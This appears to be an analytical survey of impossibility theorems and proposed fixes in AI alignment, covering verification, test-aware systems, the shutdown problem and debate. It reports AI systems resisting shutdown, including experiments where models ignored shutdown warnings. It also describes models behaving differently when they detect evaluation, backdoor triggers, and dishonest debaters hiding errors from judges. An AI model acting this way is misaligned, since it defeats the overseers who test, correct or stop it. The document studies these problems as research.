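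Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling. They argue that this won't help with a superintelligence, because its developers will write it in a language that can express any program, and the superintelligence will take the state of the world as input. The choice of language doesn't distinguish a superintelligence from restricted programs, since people write elevator software in such languages too. The argument about inputs is stronger, because nobody can list all the relevant states of the world or say exactly which of them count as harm. But that would still be true if someone found a way to solve the halting problem.

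An argument against guaranteed alignment therefore has to use something that is true of AI systems and false of elevators.

### A rulebook for every safe program

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a related theorem about AI assistants that write programs. A gatekeeper reads each program and decides whether it may run, using a rulebook in which every approval comes with a certificate that a computer can check in finite time. One requirement is that a program must never perform a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. The theorem is that any such rulebook that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe ones.

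For any rulebook that certifies only safe programs, we can write a safe program that it cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook contained such a certificate, the program would find it and open the safe, so the rulebook would certify an unsafe program. Therefore no certificate exists, and the program searches forever without opening the safe. We could add this program to the rulebook, but the longer rulebook would have an exception of its own. If the code that checks certificates is n bits long, the exception can be written in only slightly more than n bits.

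Some of the missed programs look ordinary. A short program could check the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody has found such a number below 4 × 10¹⁸, but certifying the program as safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which says there are none.

Other rules are even harder to check by watching a program run. A gatekeeper who sees a program open the safe has proof that it broke a rule against doing so. But if the rule is that every request must eventually get an answer, watching can never prove a violation, because a slow answer may still come. It can't prove compliance either, because the next request may go unanswered.

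If the rule covers only a program's first million steps, the gatekeeper can check it by running the program for that long. But no method that is right about every program can be much faster than running it, because a program can run that method on itself and then do the opposite of the verdict.

Pérez-Acle notes that the theorems concern the worst case, give no probability of harm, and do not show that AI agents now in use will fail. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficult cases were rare. A gatekeeper can also work without the right verdict on every program, as long as it has a list it can check that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. For example, a company that only wants programs for turning spreadsheets into reports loses nothing by refusing the program about prime numbers.

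In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) uses a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to conclude that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails (the rules that decide which requests a chatbot accepts). The proof shows that no checker can verify every true statement of the form "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n bits." But a guardrail can block a prompt without verifying any such statement. A guardrail that blocks all prompts blocks all the harmful ones, so the conclusion cannot be right as stated. At most, a proof could show that no guardrail blocks every harmful prompt while still accepting the harmless ones.

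### Building a system that comes with a proof

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) give the main reply to arguments from Rice's theorem in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept the theorem and conclude that developers should build AI systems from proven parts instead of checking arbitrary systems afterward. If developers start with components proven to have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, they can build infinitely many systems that provably have that property.

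For example, a classifier might output the probability that a picture shows a cat. Adding a final step that maps any number to one between 0 and 1 ensures that the output is in that range, whatever the rest of the network computes, which training alone does not ensure.

A more general design adds a second program, the judge, which inspects every output. The system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless substitute, so no rejected output can get out. This works only if the model always stops, because the judge cannot inspect an output that never comes. Developers already cut off a language model's response after a fixed number of steps. But if they run the model in a loop, as an agent, they also need to limit the loop and have the judge inspect the whole series of actions.

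The guarantee depends on how accurate the judge is. A judge that accepts only numbers between 0 and 1 is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write one that recognizes every plan that would harm people. Melo and colleagues take the judge as given and say that defining it is the main practical difficulty. Großmann reports that, under cryptographic assumptions, filters much weaker than the model they guard also cannot catch every harmful prompt.

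Melo and colleagues also point out that making a system stop only makes its alignment decidable, not guaranteed. A decidable question can still be impractical to answer. We could check a network by trying every possible input, but even prompts of just 40 characters, at 8 bits each, have 2³²⁰ possibilities, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) objects that a proof about one finite machine is little use if the machine can rewrite itself, because the guarantee would have to cover whatever the machine becomes. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every self-modifying program whether its next version will still be safe. A second AI as supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI that needs verifying.

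But developers don't need a procedure for every program here either. A system could reject any change to itself that lacks a proof that the change preserves safety, and a computer can check such a proof step by step. Gumbau Mezquita counts measures like this as sacrifices, usually of generality, and concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can keep its certificate.

An elevator seems to be a counterexample. Its controller could learn a new schedule every night but have no access to the fixed part that keeps the motor off while the doors are open. A single proof would then cover every future version. Gumbau Mezquita could answer that an elevator is not a general intelligence. The argument would then need a reason why a general system cannot have such a part, and Rice's theorem doesn't provide one. A better reason might be that for most kinds of harm, nobody knows what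 the fixed part should check.

### Learning what people want from what they do

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an AI that hasn't been told what people want cannot learn it just by watching them.

A person's behavior can be modeled as the product of two hidden things, a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function records how much the person wants each outcome. The planner is how the person turns those wants into actions, including any mistakes and biases. Suppose someone always orders tea instead of coffee. They may prefer tea and choose sensibly, prefer coffee but always choose the drink they like less, or have no preference and order tea out of habit. All three explanations predict the same orders.

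The theorem is that every reward function fits every pattern of behavior, because there is always some planner that would turn that reward function into that behavior. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the AI knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Whatever the AI then does, there is at least one reward function that fits the evidence and under which the AI falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest shortfall possible.

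Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, and "this person wants to do exactly what they do" adds almost nothing to that. A realistic account of someone's wants and biases is longer. Reversing the realistic account, so that the person wants the opposite of everything and always chooses the worst option, takes only a few more symbols. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem, because program length depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

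The result rules out learning what people want from behavior and simplicity alone. It still allows learning from behavior combined with an assumption about how people choose, such as that they usually pick what they want when the options are few and familiar. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and note that people must share some of them, because people often agree about who is acting irrationally. Without such assumptions, nobody could know that a friend likes tea. The theorem doesn't show whether anyone can state assumptions good enough for a powerful AI.

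### Systems that recognize a test

A fixed list of test questions cannot guarantee that a system is harmless, since a harmful system may give the same answers. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, adds that a system may behave differently because it can tell when someone is testing it.

In one example, an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts but in only half of the layouts the agent meets later. An agent that is careful when it sees guardrails and takes risky shortcuts when it doesn't will pass every test, and more tests of the same kind will never reveal the shortcuts. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and to behave differently otherwise.

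The theorem assumes that there are two systems that act alike in every test and differently elsewhere. Its conclusion, that the tests cannot tell them apart, follows almost immediately. Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as "not intended as a universal impossibility result," and it does not estimate how likely training is to produce such a system.

A second result shows that a system can change its behavior between tests and real use only to the extent that it can tell them apart. If the clues available to it carry I nats of information about which situation it is in (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the probability of any action can differ by at most √(2I) between the two. If I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. Testers can therefore get better evidence by making tests look like ordinary use. But to lower the limit to 0.1 percentage points, I must be no more than 0.0000005,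 so tests must be almost indistinguishable from real use before this bound excludes rare but disastrous actions.

### What a run of clean tests shows

Testing can still provide a guarantee if we are willing to accept a small chance of failure. If a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, it will pass n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n, so after n tests with no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below that value.

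After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, and after a million it is three in a million. At that second rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. To show that failures happen less than once in a billion requests, we would need about three billion tests without a failure.

The bound applies only to the kind of inputs the tests used. A million ordinary conversations will not reveal a backdoor triggered only by a secret phrase, but an attacker who knows the phrase can use it every time. A thousand rewordings of one question are also not independent tests, and we may learn little more from them than from a single question. Finally, the tester has to recognize failures when they occur.

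The same rule helps to assess *The Alignment Trap* (2025), which presents five lines of proof that alignment is impossible and calls them "an airtight case." It includes a theorem that, under general conditions, any impossibility result for zero error also holds when some error is acceptable. The conditions matter because some impossibility results hold only for zero error. For example, no number of tests without a failure can show that a failure rate is exactly zero, but 3,000 are enough to show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1% for inputs of the tested kind.

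Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, found that when there are very many possible situations, a limited sample will miss some rare ones with severe consequences. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where safety matters most instead of spreading it evenly. The paper also gives algorithms that achieve alignment within its model, so readers can see the gap between the limits and the methods.

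### Does access to a model's internals help?

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) combines an argument about computation with one about evidence. An ideal verifier would never certify a misaligned system (soundness), never reject an aligned one (completeness), and finish in polynomial time (tractability). Agarwal argues that a verifier can have any two of these properties but not all three.

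The argument about computation uses Rice's theorem for systems that can run any program. Current language models have a fixed limit on input length, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to them. For these models, Agarwal relies on a proof that checking even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can check these properties for every network. The result covers verifiers that read a network's weights, but like other NP-completeness results, it concerns the worst case.

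The argument about evidence is that a verifier can test only finitely many inputs. In Agarwal's example, each system takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if it is above that system's threshold. A system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different answers only to numbers between those values, so testing other numbers cannot distinguish them.

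But a tester who knows the standard would try 0.05 itself, where the two systems give different answers. Agarwal's general bound avoids this problem by fixing the tests first and then choosing the standard they handle worst. A verifier that can look inside the system needs no test, because it can read the threshold and compare it with 0.05.

The argument about evidence therefore covers only verifiers that learn about a system by testing it. Agarwal tried a different kind of verifier on a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. It takes a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output. It certified a safety property for infinitely many inputs, making up 49% of the relevant region. For the whole region, the calculated range was too wide to show whether the property held.

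An exact method could have settled the question for this network. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. Within each piece the output changes at a constant rate in any direction, so its lowest value is at a corner, and a computer can check all the corners. The number of pieces grows very fast as networks get larger, so nobody can check a large language model this way.

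Access to a model's internals removes the obstacle of limited evidence but not the computational one. Researchers hope to avoid the full calculation by working out what particular parts of a model do. Santos-Grueiro notes that showing that an internal feature reflects dependable alignment, and not just good behavior in tests, remains an open problem. These theorems do not show that this approach cannot be made to work.

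Agarwal also describes what we can do if we give up one of the three properties. With more time, exact methods can verify small networks, such as those in simple controllers. With a smaller set of inputs, faster methods can verify larger networks, though it may be hard to ensure that real inputs stay within the set. If we accept a small chance of certifying a bad system, we can use statistical tests, as in nearly all current evaluations. Agarwal recommends that anyone making a safety claim state which property they gave up and what the claim doesn't cover.

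### Who has to prove what

People who accept all these theorems can still disagree about who has to prove their case. Yampolskiy, who requires complete safety, thinks alignment researchers should first have shown that the problem is solvable.

The evidence someone should need depends on what they want to do. Someone who wants to release a dangerous system should have to show that it is safe enough, whether or not anyone has proved that safety is impossible. Regulators treat new medicines this way. Someone who wants to work on an alignment technique should not need a proof that it will succeed, because the usual way to show that a problem is solvable is to solve it. Someone who says that a technique can never work needs evidence that covers every version of it.

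*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) supports a demanding standard for release. Unlike ordinary AI research, which shows what a system can do, alignment research has to show that nobody can make the system do certain things, even by attacking it. The paper recommends treating a safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe tests. A developer can meet this standard without a mathematical proof, so the theorems about perfect verifiers don't show that meeting it is impossible.

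Some opponents of AI development base their case for impossibility on evolution rather than computation. Machines do well in conditions that would kill people, such as the extreme temperatures needed to make computer chips. In a self-sufficient population of machines, parts that happen to promote their own survival and spread would become more common, whatever values the designers started with. They conclude that the machines would eventually make Earth uninhabitable for people.

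A critic replied that the argument from evolution describes a pressure, not a logical necessity. Designers could try to build in resistance to it, and societies sometimes resist such pressures for many generations, as with the Hindu ban on eating cattle. The critic concluded that the argument can show at most that safe AI is impossible in practice. A defender answered that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI companies. That is fair as a point about policy, since a government can restrict a technology as too risky without proving that it can never be made safe. But showing practical impossibility still requires evidence of how strong the pressure would be and how well designers could correct for it, and the argument provides no estimate of either.

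Großmann questions whether anyone can solve alignment once and for all. People disagree about values, and their values change, partly because of AI. Even systems that each follow a fixed target can cause harm together, through competition or by changing how institutions work. Großmann therefore regards alignment as a useful way to control risk, but not a substitute for laws and other social protections.

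This matters for proposals to halt AI development until someone solves the alignment problem. Großmann attributes this position to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. The halt would never end if a solution had to guarantee alignment for every system in every situation. But none of these theorems rules out a particular system meeting a stated standard under stated conditions. If that counts as a solution, people could agree in advance on what evidence would be enough to end the halt.

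## Shutdown: theorems that showed which assumption to drop

An *agent* here is an AI system that chooses a series of actions to pursue a goal. Most goals give an agent a reason to avoid being turned off, because it can achieve more while running. The *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its off switch, neither prevents nor causes that press, and otherwise pursues its goal competently. The first designs failed, and later theorems showed researchers which assumptions they could try to drop.

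### Utility indifference

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that maximize expected *utility*, a number that scores each outcome. The simplest design scores the agent on its ordinary task unless someone presses a shutdown button, in which case it scores the agent on shutting down properly. But if the score for shutting down is too low, the agent gains by blocking the button, and if it is too high, the agent gains by getting the button pressed.

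*Utility indifference*, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, adds a correction to S so that the two cases always balance. If the agent's first action is a, the correction is

f(a) = E[N | unpressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a],

where E means the expected value. If the agent expects 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, the correction is 8, and a press is worth 2 + 8 = 10. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it never accepts a lower expected N just to change the chance of a press.

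They also found two faults, one of which concerns machines that the agent builds. Suppose the agent can raise N from 10 to 10.1 by building machines that ignore the button, which lowers S from 2 to −1,000. The correction rises to 1,010.1, so building the machines is worth 10.1 whether or not the button is pressed, and the agent builds them. It would do so however small the gain and however bad the failure to shut down. *Human Control* (2023) later modeled the agent's decision to obey separately from whether the agent and its subagents have shut down.

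The other fault is that the agent tries to avoid bad news. Suppose N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent can build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, when N is 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 too, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead plan to do damage whenever things went badly, so that people would press it.

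These results refuted one formula and revealed a conflict between two requirements, since an agent that acts exactly like an N-maximizer until the button is pressed will not give up any N to keep its machines safe. Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of hypothetical reasoning might fix the coin problem, but that the other fault would be harder to fix. They claimed only that "it seems possible that no simple combination" of the two scores would work.

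In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) responded with a more elaborate construction that adds a safety layer to a utility-maximizing agent. Holtman proved that in a large class of model worlds the agent does not resist changes to its goals. The agent also has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. The proof does not cover worlds with hostile forces strong enough to break the safety features.

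### Three theorems about the button

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves what follows from conditions that a competent agent would seem to meet. In the table below, X, Y and Z are *lotteries*, meaning sets of possible futures with a probability for each. X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y, and X ≽ Y means that it likes X at least as much as Y.

| Condition | What it requires | Used in theorem |
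|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | Whether X ≽ Y doesn't depend on what else is available | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | 1, 2, 3 |
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both | 2, 3 |
| Better chances | For p > q, X ≻ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Y | 1 |
| Backward induction | The agent predicts its next choice and takes it into account now | 1 |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | Tampering with the button matters only through its effects | 1 |
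| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference | 1 |
| Pareto indifference | Futures with the same success at every step and the same shutdown time are equally good | 3 |
| Patience | The agent will give up some success now for enough success later | 3 |

The first theorem is that an agent will try to prevent a press of the shutdown button if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it prefers one. One example is an agent that has three possible actions and will discover 4 facts if someone presses the button and 10 if nobody does.

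| Action | Chance of a press | Expected number of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 |

The theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate averages. If the agent prefers the future with 10 facts, it chooses Prevent, because under the better chances condition it wants that future to be as likely as possible. If it preferred early shutdown, it would choose Cause.

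An agent with no preference between the two futures would have no such reason to interfere, but the second theorem shows that this is rare if preferences are complete. Suppose an agent can have a short or a long life and discover 0 to 5 facts in either, and that it prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. If it has no preference between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, it must prefer a short life with 4 facts to that long life. Each long life can therefore tie with at most one short life, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long life are ties, and the agent has a preference in the rest.

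The third theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes interfere with the button even when it must give up something it values. If an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and places no value on a day without discoveries, it would give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering tomorrow's 101. More patient agents are more useful, but they will also give up more to influence the button.

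### Choosing completeness

An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of these conditions. As with other no-go theorems, dropping any one of the premises might therefore avoid the result. For each condition, Thornley asked whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether that would keep the agent safe.

An agent without backward induction wouldn't think one step ahead, and one that violated the better chances condition could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. An impatient agent would be less useful. Utility indifference violates option set independence, but it has the faults that Soares and colleagues found. An agent could be trained to dislike tampering with the button, but the dislike might cover only the kinds of tampering that came up in training, or be too weak when the agent has a lot to gain.

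In 2024 Thornley found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes, and mentioned work in progress on completeness. The theorems narrowed the search, but choosing to drop completeness took a further argument, which Thornley (2025) makes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*.

People often have incomplete preferences. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Giving each flavor a single score can't represent this, because if both mints tie with pistachio, they must have the same score as each other.

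Thornley proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent prefers some lives to others of the same length, but has no preference between lives of different lengths, meaning that it chooses between them at random, however good or bad they are. The first theorem does not apply to such an agent, because it covers only agents that prefer one of the two futures. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, using a model in which an AI system assists a person.

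Thornley argues that a POST agent would not resist shutdown at random, because outside simple test environments every action leaves some chance of each length, so the agent never chooses between definite lengths. With some further conditions, POST then implies *neutrality*, meaning the agent never gives up anything it values to shift probability between lengths.

For example, an agent whose goal is to make paperclips can allow or resist shutdown. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip now and has a 10% chance of surviving to make 2 more. If it resists, it makes none now and has a 90% chance of surviving to make 2. Resisting gives more paperclips on average (1.8 instead of 1.2), so an ordinary maximizer resists. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each possible lifespan. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip instead of 0 in the short life, and 3 instead of 2 in the long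 one, so the neutral agent allows it.

This argument has exceptions. If surviving after resistance were evidence that the agent was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips, resisting would look better in the long life and neutrality would not settle the choice. Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence, so the agent would barely resist. In Thornley's example, this raises its chance of survival only from 10% to 10.01%. An agent might also build others that resist shutdown, as in the 2015 problem. Thornley expects it to copy itself instead, which is easier and produces other neutral agents.

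### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a way to train POST and tested it on simple agents in one *gridworld*, a small maze of squares. The agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same maze many times without remembering which lengths it chose before. The reward for a coin of value c is

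λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, i is the number of the round, k is the number of available lengths, a is how often the agent chose this length in earlier rounds, and m is the most it could collect in a life of this length.

Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long life in each of the first four rounds. In the fifth, the multiplier is 0.9² = 0.81 for another long life and 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 for a short one. The agent should alternate, but it can't remember its earlier choices, so its best option is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible in that time.

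Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks with this reward on 976 mazes and tested them on 200 other mazes based on new designs. They measured *usefulness*, the share of the available coin value that an agent collected given the length it chose, and *neutrality*, how evenly it chose between lengths. In mazes with two lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. With one training algorithm, agents trained with the new reward scored 0.74 on usefulness and 0.75 on neutrality, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0.67 and 0. A second algorithm gave similar results. The agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training mazes, so choosing lengths at random may have helped the agents with the new reward avoid memorizing those mazes.

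The same group trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 multiple-choice descriptions of such mazes. On 1,000 new ones, it chose the best long life 436 times and the best short life 564 times. Another test used 100 prompts in which the model could influence when a human overseer would shut it down. In one prompt, leaving the overseer alone gave more coins at each length (21 instead of 8, and 46 instead of 30), but influencing the overseer made the long life more likely and gave slightly more coins on average. Models with ordinary training influenced the overseer 91% of the time, compared with 47% for models trained with the new reward.

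A neutral agent would never do this. Each prompt offered two options, so a rate of 47% could also mean that the model had learned to pick at random. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* uses two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cullen and colleagues report that the new reward cut these models' average probability of paying to influence shutdown by about half. Qwen's dropped from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from 0.59 to 0.01 for Qwen and from 0.53 to 0 for Llama. This is better evidence that the training carries over to new situations, though both models are still far from neutral.

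### Objections and replies

Incomplete preferences may not last. Ordinary training environments always have a best policy that makes no random choices, so training could remove the randomness. Hiding the agent's past choices solves this problem in the experiments. Making POST reliable in a powerful agent may still be as hard as giving the agent the right goals. Thornley expects POST to be easier because developers can observe when an agent shut down and reward it accurately, but Cullen and colleagues have yet to compare the two.

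Another objection is that others could exploit such an agent. It might trade mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up worse off. An agent that foresaw this might complete its own preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can instead stick to a plan, for instance by refusing plain mint once it has given up mint with chips. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices affect preferences in this way, but Thornley's argument requires only that developers can train an agent to do it.

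In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that POST makes agents less useful. A POST agent in a maze would choose the short life half the time, even if it could collect far more coins by living longer. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss. An agent that always chose the length that yielded more coins would have the preference they are trying to avoid.

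Thornley argues that the loss is smaller in realistic settings, where no action determines the length with certainty. With some further conditions, a neutral agent adds up the value of each option over the possible lengths, ignoring how likely they are. Suppose it can earn $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. Over the two lengths, taking the $1 is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and investing is worth 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. Because the sum ignores probabilities, developers have to decide during training how much each length counts.

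Thorstad also questions whether the theorems describe the danger correctly. An agent can infer from a shutdown request that people expect something bad to happen, and if it cares about what people want, it may then prefer to shut down. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which the three most capable of 13 models ignored a shutdown warning and kept working on math problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply.

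This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the theorems to predict that AI systems will resist shutdown. It matters less for POST, which Thornley intends as a backup in case developers fail to make an agent care about what people want. Whether the backup is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely that failure is, which the theorems don't show.

### Keeping completeness

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, dropped a different premise. The agent's preferences stay complete, but it is no longer indifferent to tampering with the button. It has five separate scores, for deferring to people, preserving their access to the switch, telling the truth, having little impact on its surroundings, and doing its task. These are weighted so that a higher priority always outweighs the lower ones. For example, if the other four scores can add at most 5 points and any failure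 to defer loses at least 6, no success at the task can make up for that failure.

Nayebi proved that such an agent behaves as intended in a simple game where a person can switch it off, and extended the result to agents that take many steps and create other agents. If the learned scores have small errors, the probability of a violation stays below a stated limit. Completeness is therefore compatible with safe shutdown within this model.

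The gaps between the weights address Thornley's concern that an aversion to tampering might be too weak, but not the concern that it might be too narrow. The guarantee still depends on how accurately the score for deference detects kinds of manipulation that didn't come up in training. Nayebi also used the halting problem to show that no algorithm can always tell whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate the safety conditions, though efficient checks are possible over a limited number of steps.

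## Debate: a counterexample, a partial repair and no theorem

Unlike research on shutdown, which began with designs that failed, research on debate began with a theorem in its favor. The main objection to debate came two years later, from experiments with people.

### The proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI agents, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said more that was true and useful, and one agent's win is the other's loss. If the question is where to go on vacation, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because the debate follows a single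 line of argument.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues said only experiments could show whether this is true in a given setting, but they supported it with an analogy from complexity theory.

A judge that is a polynomial-time program can solve the problems in P on its own. If Alice can give it evidence to check, it can also confirm "yes" answers to problems in NP. If Bob can reply, it can settle questions such as "is there a plan to which nobody has a good objection?" With a polynomial number of turns, it can settle every problem in PSPACE (those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory). The proof is short because we can rewrite any such problem as a game that Alice can win exactly when the answer is yes.

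For example, Alice might state how many prime numbers there are below 2³⁰⁰. She also has to state how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two counts is wrong too, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, and after 300 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test for primality.

Bob can do this only if he knows which half is wrong. The best counting method Irving and colleagues knew of would take about 10⁴⁵ steps for this range, far more than any computer can perform. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that they play perfectly and that the judge is always right about the last, simple question. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of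 Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude that people could supervise systems that solve PSPACE problems, and argues that research on oversight should focus on learning.

Within these assumptions, the theorem is robust. It needs only a judge who answers questions, whereas the proof of IP = PSPACE, which needs only one prover, has to turn the judge's reasoning into a polynomial, and nobody can do that with a human. The judge's time isn't an obstacle either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that if a debate can settle a problem at all, the judge needs to look at only about log n bits of it, where n is the size of the problem.

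So in 2018, nobody could say that a weak judge made supervision impossible in principle. It was still an open question whether debate would work with debaters of limited ability.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests of debate in which people argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them, for example by making evasive debaters state explicit claims. The researchers then found a strategy that they could not stop.

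The dishonest debater gives a long argument that contains an error, and neither debater knows where it is. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong, then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. Because the answer is wrong, at least one of these two statements must be false, but the opponent can't tell which. The dishonest debater then defends each statement in the same way, so after ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and the error could be in any of them.

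Suppose an argument depends on all of its 1,000 steps being true, and exactly one is false. A judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error. Checking 100 different steps raises the chance to 10%, and reaching 95% takes 950 checks. An honest argument can also have 1,000 steps, and the dishonest debater can claim that one of them must be wrong. A judge who starts out thinking an argument is equally likely to have one false step or none, checks 100 steps and finds no error should still think there is a 47% chance that it has one.

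Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that simple tests show is not prime, although nobody had found its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no factors by arguing that it has none below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range. A judge might notice that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, and so distrust the argument, but the physics arguments contained no such clue.

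Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a much smaller class than PSPACE. A conclusion in MA has a proof short enough for a debater to write out and for the judge to check using random choices.

### One protocol or all of them?

The strategy defeats any protocol that treats an opponent's failure to find an error as evidence that there isn't one. If a protocol instead rejected every argument unless someone had checked each step, it would reject long honest arguments.

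If the honest and dishonest arguments look the same under a protocol, the protocol must treat them alike. The same reasoning shows why a fixed list of test questions cannot guarantee that a system is harmless. However, a protocol can avoid being fooled by rejecting both arguments, or it can require a kind of argument in which a single hidden error doesn't matter. The counterexample therefore refuted one version of debate, and the other versions must either risk accepting some false arguments or reject some true ones.

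Barnes and Christiano claimed only that they "can't see a way to distinguish" the two kinds of argument, which is the weaker of Yudkowsky's two senses of "impossible," and they wrote that the problem might be a quantitative limitation. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that there was still no good solution, and that any method of scalable oversight could run into the same problem if people used it to supervise superhuman systems. If he is right, the problem is a reason to worry about scalable oversight in general, but not to abandon debate for another such method.

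### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate*. Alice must write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob has enough computing power to examine every step, so he can find any false one, and the judge has to check only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win with polynomial computation, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more.

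This solves the problem for the argument with 1,000 steps, because Bob reads them all. It saves time for the judge but not for the debaters. If a question splits into 99 parts, each of those into 99 more, and so on for ten layers, the full argument has about 9 × 10¹⁹ parts, too many to write out.

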